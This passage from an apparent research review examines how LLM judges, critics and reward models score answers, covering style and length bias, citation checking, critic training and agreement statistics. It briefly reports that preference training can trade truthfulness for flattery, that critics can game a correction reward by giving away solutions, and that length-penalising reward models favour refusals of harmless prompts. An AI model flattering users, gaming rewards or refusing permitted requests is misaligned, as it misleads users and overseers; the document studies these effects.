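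Essays are harder to mark, for people as well as models. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer from a Thai bar exam that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. Three AI judges scored it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The answer reached the right conclusion but did not cite the decisive section of the law. The examiner who gave it 1 and all three AI judges identified this omission, but the examiner deducted far more for it. The AI scores are close to the human average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a score near that average.

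In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a study of a Polish legal exam, automatic marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. People also disagree with each other, even when they have a full solution to every question. The three analysts in *No Free Labels* did, and they all gave the same mark in only 54% of cases.

### Giving the critic evidence

Many answers have no official reference, but a critic can still check them against a source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system found three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

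On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims labeled by whether a source supports them, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. By the formula above, giving judges the source would raise label accuracy on pairs from about 58% to 78%. The most expensive judge, which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, did worse without the source than the cheapest did with it.

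When many answers are acceptable, giving a judge the source text is safer than giving it a reference answer. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the judge had gained from the article. The judge probably treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. References helped on questions with a single answer.

Kumar and colleagues also tested two forms of claim-by-claim checking. In one, they numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, which reduced false alarms by 14%. In the other, a small model linked each claim to the evidence and checked whether the claim followed from it. This model found 92.7% of errors, compared with 91.5% for a language model that had the source, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It performed close to chance on summaries, though, because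 they rephrase the source too freely.

A critic with a search tool has to find the source first. The most relevant 11% of a source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors, so a good search result can be short. A plausible but wrong document of the same length as the true source raised false alarms by about two-thirds. A critic that searched for the Eiffel Tower's completion date and found a page about another tower could do worse than one that hadn't searched.

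A critic can check code by running it. In OpenAI's competition experiment, automatic tests had already established which program was correct, while contractors with a critique could not reliably tell. But tests cover only the cases someone thought of. The program for opening files could pass every test with ordinary folder names and still contain the security hole that CriticGPT found.

Advice from a critic without evidence can be worse than no advice. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers after feedback from a judge that could not see the material the answers had to follow. On question answering, the system did worse than it had at the start. On instruction following, where the judge had not seen the instructions, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Just telling the system to revise its answer raised the share to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failures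 raised it to 90%. These measurements are more convincing than the theory behind them, because only 32 of the researchers' 81 tested predictions met the targets set in advance.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to a correct answer

Another remedy is to train a better critic, usually by having it imitate critiques whose verdicts were right. This can improve its verdicts without making its critiques more useful. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B this way and tested it on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The share of right verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but when the policy used the critiques to correct its solutions, its accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, or said where the error was without explaining how to fix it.

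RefCritic therefore gives the critic 1 point for a correct verdict on the solution. If the critic correctly judges a solution wrong, the policy makes eight attempts to correct it using the critic's advice, and the fraction that succeed is added to the critic's reward. The total is 1 point if no attempt succeeds and 1.375 if three do.

This table shows the policy's accuracy after one round of criticism and correction, in per cent.

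| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Imitation only | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Imitation, then verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| The same, with more verdict reward | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| The same, with both rewards in the final stage | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the correction reward, which adds 1.3 to 2.1 points. Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning on the verdict alone. With a stronger starting model, the final stage added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 but slightly lowered accuracy on the other two tests.

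Rewarding the critic only for the corrected answer doesn't work well either. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three such rewards. Two made the critic too cautious, so it left wrong answers uncorrected. The third gave extra credit for fixing wrong answers and made the critic too aggressive, so it led the policy to abandon correct ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

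Xi and colleagues solved this by training the critic on verdicts first, then adding the correction reward while still rewarding right verdicts. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 45.7% without a critic to 58.4%, and the critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time. With CTRL, an earlier method that relies on the corrected answer, accuracy was 53.9% and verdicts were right 71.4% of the time. In a test with a smaller model, leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy by 1 point, and leaving out the second lowered it by 2.7 points.

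A trained critic can sometimes help a stronger model. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generated 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem. Filtering them with the 14-billion-parameter RefCritic before a majority vote raised accuracy by 1.5 points over an unfiltered vote. Being able to solve a problem greatly helps a critic, but apparently isn't essential.

Both methods need training problems with answers that a program can check, and it is unclear how well they work for ordinary factual statements. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, one round of criticism by RefCritic raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. A critic can also earn the correction reward by giving away the solution, so Tang and colleagues removed critiques that risked this from the imitation data. For a simple fact, criticizing the answer and giving away the solution are the same thing, since the most useful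 critique of answer B is that the year should be 1889.

### Which judges can check citations?

The most detailed evidence on checking sources concerns citations. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a long report on 25 topics with 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. They edited about 60% of the claims to introduce errors. One edited claim describes a Taylor series, a way of approximating functions, as a finite sum and cites a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. For each pair, a judge decides whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim, making 1,248 decisions in total.

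Six models labelled every decision, and a human reviewed all the labels. The models all agreed on 870 decisions, and the human settled the 378 on which they disagreed. The table shows eight judges' agreement with the final labels, measured by kappa, and their cost relative to the cheapest judge.

| Judge | Relative cost | Relevance | Factual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.523 | 0.590 |
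| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.461 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.636 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.343 | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.463 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.322 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.551 | 0.701 |

GPT-5-mini is the best choice for judging relevance, and it costs a small fraction of what the most expensive judge does. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the judges on factual support, but only about 115 of the claims had real support, too few to detect modest differences.

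The paper's main measure, the F1 score for accepted citations, makes the judges look better than kappa does. GPT-5-mini scored 0.908 on relevance, but because 79.3% of the pages were relevant, a judge that accepted every page would have scored 0.885, higher than six of the eight judges.

When the judges checked whether a source supported a claim, most of their mistakes were finding errors that weren't there. They rejected at least 86% of edited claims, even for the subtlest kinds of edit, but also between 18% and 47% of the claims that the source did support. Leung and colleagues warn that a policy trained on such judgments might hedge too much or cite too little, although they did not train one.

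A judge can be accurate on the full set and still handle difficult cases poorly. On factual support, the six labelling models agreed unanimously about 509 of the 624 pairs. A judge that got all of these right and only half of the 115 disputed ones would still be 91% accurate. On the disputed cases, the labelling models matched the human's decision only 43% to 67% of the time for support and 38% to 85% for relevance. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 score for support on the full set, but on the disputed cases it fell from 0.750 to 0.672, below GPT-5.4-mini, which rose from 0.671 to 0.780.

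Some of the disagreement about relevance comes from the instructions, which also cover whether the page supports the claim. Two other weaknesses of the benchmark are that it consists of a single document and that two of the eight judges had helped produce the labels.

Leung and colleagues suggest combining several judges to reduce noise, but this works only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated another judge's wrong verdicts on a health benchmark 55.8% of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. The panel of three never beat the best single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. Disagreement among judges is still a useful sign that a person should check the case, but it won't reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

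## When is style a sign of quality, and when does it mislead?

Style is a sign of quality when it makes an answer easier to use or better to read. It misleads when it gets an answer preferred without making it better, or when it hides a fault.

The same stylistic feature can signal quality or mislead. Numbered steps help someone assembling a bookcase, but they would spoil a letter of condolence. Extra length helps if it adds something the reader wants, and confident wording helps if the writer has good grounds for confidence. "Completed in 1899" in Answer B is wrong but worded as firmly as the correct year would be, so a reward model that favours firm statements will score it too highly. In fiction, however, the prose is much of what the reader wants, so a reward model that ignored it would be of little use.

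### Crossing correctness with style

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured how much style influences reward models. For each of about 1,300 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, they collected a good answer and a bad one, mostly written by GPT-4o. They then had GPT-4o rewrite both in plainer styles, giving three versions of each answer: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three levels of difficulty.

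| | Bad answer, short | Bad answer, detailed | Bad answer, detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Good answer, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Good answer, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In one example, two explanations of Schrödinger's cat differ by a single word. The correct one mentions quantum superposition and the wrong one quantum entanglement. A reward model gave the correct explanation 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. When the wrong explanation ended with a remark about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66.

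In the Hard pairs, the bad answer has the more elaborate style. In the chat category, the short correct answers in these pairs average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the detailed wrong ones average about 400. Hard accuracy has to be read alongside Easy accuracy, because a reward model that always chose the plainer answer would score 100% on Hard and 0% on Easy without detecting any errors. Normal accuracy is the best guide to whether the model can find the error, and the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shows how much style affects its choice.

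The next table combines results from Liu and colleagues, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of scalar reward models. The figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | Scores several dimensions | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | Generative | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 |
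| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | Generative | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | Scalar | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, with more training data | Scalar | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first row shows the model with the best average in 2024. Its accuracy on Hard pairs was below the 50% expected by chance, at 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The two generative models cut the gap between Easy and Hard from 42 points to about 16, so writing out an assessment may make a model less influenced by presentation.

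Better data seems to help more, however. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models selected from public collections. In an early trial, filtering by language models alone raised the average score across several benchmarks by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. The model in the last row also learned from rejected pairs with their labels reversed, and its Hard accuracy rose by 7 points. Many of the rejected labels may have rewarded style, which could explain the gain, but the report doesn't test this. Model size matters too, since the smallest model in the series learned from the same 26 million pairs and scored only 54.8% on Hard.

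The scalar model was still competitive a year later. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the scalar model's average on RM-Bench as 92.8%, compared with 91.5% and 84.2% for two versions of the paper's own method, which has a general language model follow a reusable set of evaluation instructions.

Developers can therefore remove most of the bias that RM-Bench measures. But RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, so a reward model with a high score may still favor confident or flattering answers. The evidence that less biased reward models produce better policies is also weak. Liu and colleagues compared reward models from one series with the policies trained on them and found a correlation of 0.55 between the reward models' RM-Bench accuracy and the policies' results on other tasks. This was higher than RewardBench's 0.21, but it could still be due to chance (p = 0.07).

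### What happens when developers take length out

The bias toward longer answers starts in the preference data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from earlier work showing that people or models chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time in open datasets. Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

Wang and colleagues tried to remove it by giving some training pairs more weight and others less. They trained a reward model on about 75,000 pairs, then sampled many slightly altered copies of it. For each training pair j, they estimated

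χⱼ = −Cov(φ, ℓⱼ − L)

where φ is a copy's loss on one level of RM-Bench, ℓⱼ its loss on pair j, and L its average loss on the training data. The covariance is taken across the copies. If copies that fit pair j well tend to do badly on Hard pairs, χⱼ is positive for the Hard loss, which means that giving pair j more weight would make the model worse there. Such a pair is probably teaching the model to favour style.

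The researchers then calculated the smallest set of changes to the training pairs' weights that should raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Normal and Hard ones. About 5% of the resulting weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data. The table shows accuracy before and after, in per cent.

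| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

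In chat, the new model does equally well whether style favours the right answer or the wrong one. Its Normal accuracy barely changed, so it lost its stylistic preference but didn't get better at finding errors. Overall, it gained 14 points on Hard and lost 14 on Easy.

The fifth row shows the danger of treating length as purely stylistic. Its prompts sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The right response is a full answer, and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually much shorter. A reward model that has learned to penalize length will too often score the refusal higher.

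A second version set separate targets for each subject. It lost only 5.6 points on Easy and gained 10.2 on Hard, but accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the first version. Weighting pairs by length alone did far worse, pushing Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy and lowering RewardBench 2 accuracy by much more. All the RM-Bench gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to test the result.

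The new weights penalized answers with more bullet points and headings, but this pattern almost disappeared among pairs of similar length. Answers with lists tend to be long, so penalizing length also penalizes lists.

### People trust confident answers

Human raters share some of these faults. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models answer the same requests in different tones. One hidden instruction told the model to be cautious and uncertain, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of about 60 answers of each kind themselves. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

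| Tone of the answer | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, yet crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The samples are small, so the researchers' own percentages are rough, and the cautious answers may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. But the gap between the two columns grows from about 5 points to 22, which is hard to explain unless a confident tone makes people less suspicious.

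Complicated language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported about as many errors in simple answers as in complex ones, although the researchers found that the simple ones had more.

Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall ratings (0.68). The direction of cause is unclear, since a model may sound surer when it has a better answer. Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that such training increases confidence more than quality. They also cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that training on human preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for flattery.

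Confident false answers can distort any test that treats human preference as the standard. Suppose crowdworkers label 100 pairs, each with one true and one false answer, and choose a confident false answer in 20 of them. A critic that always picks the true answer will agree with the labels 80% of the time, while one that makes the same 20 mistakes as the crowdworkers will agree 100% of the time. High agreement with people can therefore mean that a critic has learned their mistakes, and a critic that becomes more accurate than its raters will appear to get worse.

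Human preference is still the right standard for whether people enjoy an answer or find it clear. A test of correctness needs labels that have been checked against evidence. RM-Bench has such labels, since people verified its chat answers, and programs or known solutions were used to check the code and mathematics.

### When the writing is the point

A short story usually has no correct answer to check. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from stories that Reddit users wrote for shared prompts, with readers' votes as the labels. One story counted as better than another only if it had clearly more votes despite being posted later, since older stories have had more time to collect votes.

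Length was also a problem here. The longer story won in 65% of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Without this step, a small reward model trained on far more pairs scored only 70% on the balanced test and strongly preferred the longer story.

The best scalar and generative reward models trained on the balanced pairs both agreed with readers 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose judge. Agreement was only 72% for a trained generative model that explained its choice before making it. Fein and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgments of whether a story works. Verdicts were more often right when the explanation discussed the plot, but most of its other features made little difference.

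Preferences learned from votes on human-written stories don't transfer easily to stories written by models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the scalar model picked the best and worst of each set. Crowdworkers preferred its top pick 57% of the time and its bottom pick 41%. This is a weak result for the two extremes of 64 stories, though the paper describes it as consistent agreement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

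In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used professional writers' edits instead of votes. The writers had removed clichés, padding and overwrought prose from paragraphs written by language models, and the researchers trained reward models to score the edited versions higher. They then tested a range of models on five collections of paired texts, four with expert labels and one with crowd labels.

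General-purpose judges did badly. GPT-4o averaged 40.9%, below chance, mainly because it tended to choose text written by language models. In one collection, where experts favoured the human text, it chose that text only 7.5% of the time. A Skywork reward model that scored 93% on RewardBench averaged 60.5%. The best of the specially trained models reached 74.3%, although part of its success may come from recognising machine-written text, since a commercial detector of such text, which does not assess quality, scored 65.0%.

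In this study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote reasons for each training example, modelled on a few by professional writers. Training on these critiques raised the average score of a reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B from 57.6% to 67.3% when the model had to write out its reasons, and to 70.2% when it only read the reasons during training. This seems to contradict LitBench, but the training set here had only 1,000 edited paragraphs. Reasons may add a lot to the labels when there are so few examples, while a model may learn readers' taste well enough from LitBench's 43,827 votes alone. Ye and colleagues also found that critiques added less as the number of labelled pairs grew. The best model in this study was still a much smaller one that used no written reasons.

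Experts and crowds also differ on what counts as good writing. The specially trained model that did best overall scored 51.0% on the crowd-labelled collection, no better than guessing. A reward model for prose therefore has to be trained for particular readers.

### Judges with different tastes

Language models also disagree about style. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) collected photographs from an online forum and the advice members had given the photographers. Six models wrote critiques of 100 of the photographs. Four judges, one of which was also among the six models, then chose between each model's critique and a human one. The judges saw the photograph but not who had written which critique. The table gives the average share of the 600 pairs in which each judge preferred the model's critique, under two limits on the length of that critique.

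| Judge | 50–150 words | 30–60 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.2% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.3% | 41.5% |

A researcher who used only GPT-4o as the judge would conclude that models write far more useful critiques than people do. With only Claude Opus 5, they would find a draw, or a human win if the critiques were of similar length (the human ones averaged 54 words). Both judges preferred the critiques of the two strongest models, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, to the human ones. They disagreed mostly about two small models, whose critiques GPT-4o preferred in 73% and 81% of pairs and Claude Opus 5 in 11% and 9%.

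The judges apparently read the critiques in much the same way. When two judges rated how similar each pair was in substance, on a scale from 1 to 5, their scores were within one point of each other 98% of the time. But they disagreed about what makes a critique useful. The model-written critiques covered almost everything. At least 97% of them mentioned composition, compared with 48% of the human ones. One judge may value that breadth while another wants the single most important fault. The study can't show which judge is right, because the human annotators rated only similarity, not usefulness.

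*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) found the same pattern on a much larger scale. It had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes such as clarity, detail and humour. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, but all 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent opinion found plan A more insightful.

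To measure how much each attribute counted toward a judge's overall choices, the researchers fitted a weight to each attribute so that the weighted sum predicted those choices. The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

Average agreement is high, but when judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some disputes that look like differences of taste are therefore about facts, and changing the weights won't resolve them.

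### Ways to handle style

One approach is to score style separately from correctness and then decide how much it should count. This fits JudgeProfile's finding that judges agree more on individual attributes than on which response is better. When Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to each dataset's labels, average accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. For three of the four judges tested, naming the six most important attributes in the prompt worked less well than fitting weights to those six, and for the fourth it worked about equally well.

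Separate scores for correctness and verbosity help only if they measure different things. Liu and colleagues tested Nemotron-340B, which gives each answer both scores. Its correctness scores clearly distinguished good answers from bad ones only on safety prompts. In mathematics and code, the scores of good and bad answers overlapped heavily, so setting the weight of verbosity to zero would still have left a poor measure of correctness. Fitted weights can also reflect a quirk of the test. In the RM-Bench pairs that Cao and colleagues used, style alone strongly predicted the label, and several judges reached almost perfect accuracy after reweighting. Excluding RM-Bench, the average gain from reweighting was 4.0 points.

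Another approach is to control for style statistically. A developer can add the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the probability of preferring answer A is

σ(r_A − r_B + γ(length_A − length_B))

and then drop the length term when scoring new answers. Suppose raters prefer answer A about the Eiffel Tower with probability 0.70, which corresponds to a total of 0.85 inside the brackets. Answer A is 44 words longer. If γ is 0.02 per word, length accounts for 0.88, and the two answers' own scores are almost equal.

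This correction needs no new labels and works for any feature that a program can count, though confidence is much harder to count than words. But γ is an average over the whole dataset, so if longer answers tend to be more complete or more accurate, γ absorbs some of that value and the correction penalises useful detail. In this example, it would have discounted answer A's real advantage, the correct date. Balancing the data, as in LitBench, avoids choosing a formula but discards labelled pairs. Neither method deals with a feature that nobody thought to measure.

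The remaining approach is to keep style out of the critique, either by telling the critic to ignore style or by deleting its remarks about it. Critics sometimes cite bullet points as the reason for a correct verdict, and a reward model can't learn to reward bullet points from a critique that never mentions them. However, the reward model still processes the formatting in the answer itself, and a confident tone may lead the critic to write "The date is accurate" without mentioning tone. No published study appears to have tested this approach directly.

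Removing differences in style from the answers before the critic or the reward model sees them might work better. RM-Bench gives a rough idea of the benefit. The best model of 2024 averaged 70.1% over all nine pairings and 74.7% when the styles matched, so rewriting every answer in one style might have gained it nearly 5 points. For the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model, the same comparison suggests a gain of less than 1 point. Rewriting would add a step for each answer, and the rewriting model might correct or introduce errors. In a poem or a story, it would also remove differences in style that the reward model is supposed to judge.

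## Do a critic's scores on each dimension agree with human scores?

A critic's scores usually agree only partly with human scores. Most critics rank answers roughly as people do, but some are much stricter or more lenient than people. If an answer seems especially good or bad on one dimension, that can also bias the critic's scores on the others. Agreement varies between dimensions, partly because people disagree more about some of them.

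### Same ranking, different scores

Suppose people and a critic each rate five answers for correctness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Critic | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A common measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two scores for answer i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Subtracting the averages removes any constant difference, so r is 1 here, the highest possible value. Spearman's rank correlation, which applies the same formula to the answers' ranks, is also 1. Yet with a pass mark of 3, people would pass four answers and the critic only two.

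The two sets of scores differ in severity, a rater's steady tendency to score lower or higher than others. The simplest measure of severity is the average difference between the two sets, which is −1 here.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, makes the same critic look useless. It is −0.25, because the critic's scores never match the human scores, whereas chance would produce 20% agreement. Quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, is 0.68. The correlation and the average difference together show something that neither kappa does, which is that the critic ranks the answers perfectly but scores every one a point lower than people do.

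Comparing judges' agreement on ranking with their agreement on absolute scores can also rule out differences in severity as the cause of disagreement. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judge models agreed poorly on some measures. Their agreement was almost the same on ranking as on absolute scores, so they must have ranked the answers differently.

As with checklists, raw agreement makes a critic look better than it is when one label is much more common than the others. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. The paper attributes this gap to balanced labels, but with two balanced labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The reported figures imply chance agreement of about 71%, which requires uneven labels.

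Kappa has the opposite problem, because it can be low even when raters rarely disagree. Suppose a person and a critic each reject 5 of 100 answers, but only one answer is on both lists. They agree on 92% of the answers, and kappa is 0.16. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason and reports raw agreement with two statistics that are less sensitive to imbalance. One of them would be 0.84 in this example. But the low kappa is informative here, because the critic found only one of the five answers that the person rejected. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement. Adding the four counts used to calculate them would show which errors the critic makes.

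### When a strict critic does no harm

A critic that scores every answer too low by the same amount does no harm in pairwise training, because the loss uses only differences between scores. The same is true if the critic is one point too strict on correctness for every answer and the reward is a weighted sum of the dimension scores. Such a constant error also doesn't change which policy earns the highest reward.

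The offset no longer cancels in these cases:

- The developer uses a fixed threshold, for example by discarding every answer that scores below 3 for correctness.
- Different critics, or different versions of one critic, score the two answers.
- The scores reach the end of the scale. A critic that is one point too strict but can't go below 1 gives the same score to answers that people rate 1 and 2.
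- The offset depends on the answer, as when a critic is harsher on long answers or kinder to its own.

A critic can also use too little of the scale. If its correctness scores range from 1 to 5 but its style scores are always 3 or 4, then with equal weights, style can change the total only a quarter as much as correctness can. The developer's weights then don't reflect how much each dimension affects the total.

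### Noisy raters and small samples

Even an ideal critic can't match human scores perfectly if the human scores contain noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between answers. If people's errors and the critic's are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × critic reliability)

If the human scores have a reliability of 0.6 and the critic's scores 0.9, the correlation between them can't be expected to exceed about 0.73, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An observed correlation of 0.50 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.68.

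Averaging ratings from more people raises this ceiling. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the average of three people's has a reliability of 3 × 0.6 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or 0.82, and the ceiling rises to 0.86. Averaging repeated scores from the critic also raises it. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, when a judge rated each answer ten times, at least one in five ratings differed from its most frequent rating for that answer.

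The formula fails if people and the critic share mistakes, such as trusting assertive answers, because shared errors raise the correlation.

Small samples add further uncertainty. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r is to convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n answers. For r = 0.5 and 200 answers, the 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.60. With 50 answers, it runs from 0.26 to 0.68, which could mean either a poor critic or a fairly good one. The calculation assumes independent answers, so the real interval is probably wider if many of the answers are to the same prompts.

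### An audit of twelve essay judges

In the most thorough study of severity, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 2,377 student essays, most of them three times each. The models did not write critiques, so the results may not apply to critics used for reward models.

Of these essays, 977 were Brazilian practice essays for the national ENEM exam, which has five criteria worth up to 200 points each. The table shows the results for six of the 12 judges on these 977 essays.

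| Judge | Average difference from human score, out of 1,000 | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

All 12 correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient and the strictest judge were 219 points apart. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation but was 147 points stricter than the human markers, so choosing a judge by correlation alone would miss differences in strictness.

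The correlations may look low partly because of the human scores, whose reliability is unknown. Two trained raters scored each of the other 1,400 essays, which were in English. Depending on the set of essays, the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.69 with the first rater's, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the second rater's. In one set, the best judge's correlation with the first rater was higher than the second rater's.

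The judges, however, differed far more in severity than the people did. The two human raters' average scores were at most 1% of the scale apart, while those of the most lenient and strictest judges were 15% to 33% apart. Eleven judges will naturally have a wider range than two people, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large among the judges.

Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against the human scores. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to estimate the judge's average offset and removed it. Wrong fails dropped to 10%, but wrong passes rose to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. Correcting for severity can't fix errors in how a judge ranks essays. Scoring each essay several times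 made the scores steadier but not much closer to human ones.

The judges' severity also seemed to depend on the quality of the essay. They scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points higher than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. This is partly a statistical artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that people overrated. On the English essays, where a second rater allowed a fairer test, the pattern held in two of the four sets, was absent in one and reversed in the other. Where the pattern holds, a critic can rank answers correctly but will understate the gap between good and bad ones.

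Severity changed in all five comparisons between an older and a newer version of a model. Scores dropped by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The smallest change was a drop of 19 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would change while agreement stayed the same, but weighted kappa also changed in four of the five cases. One model became unavailable during the study.

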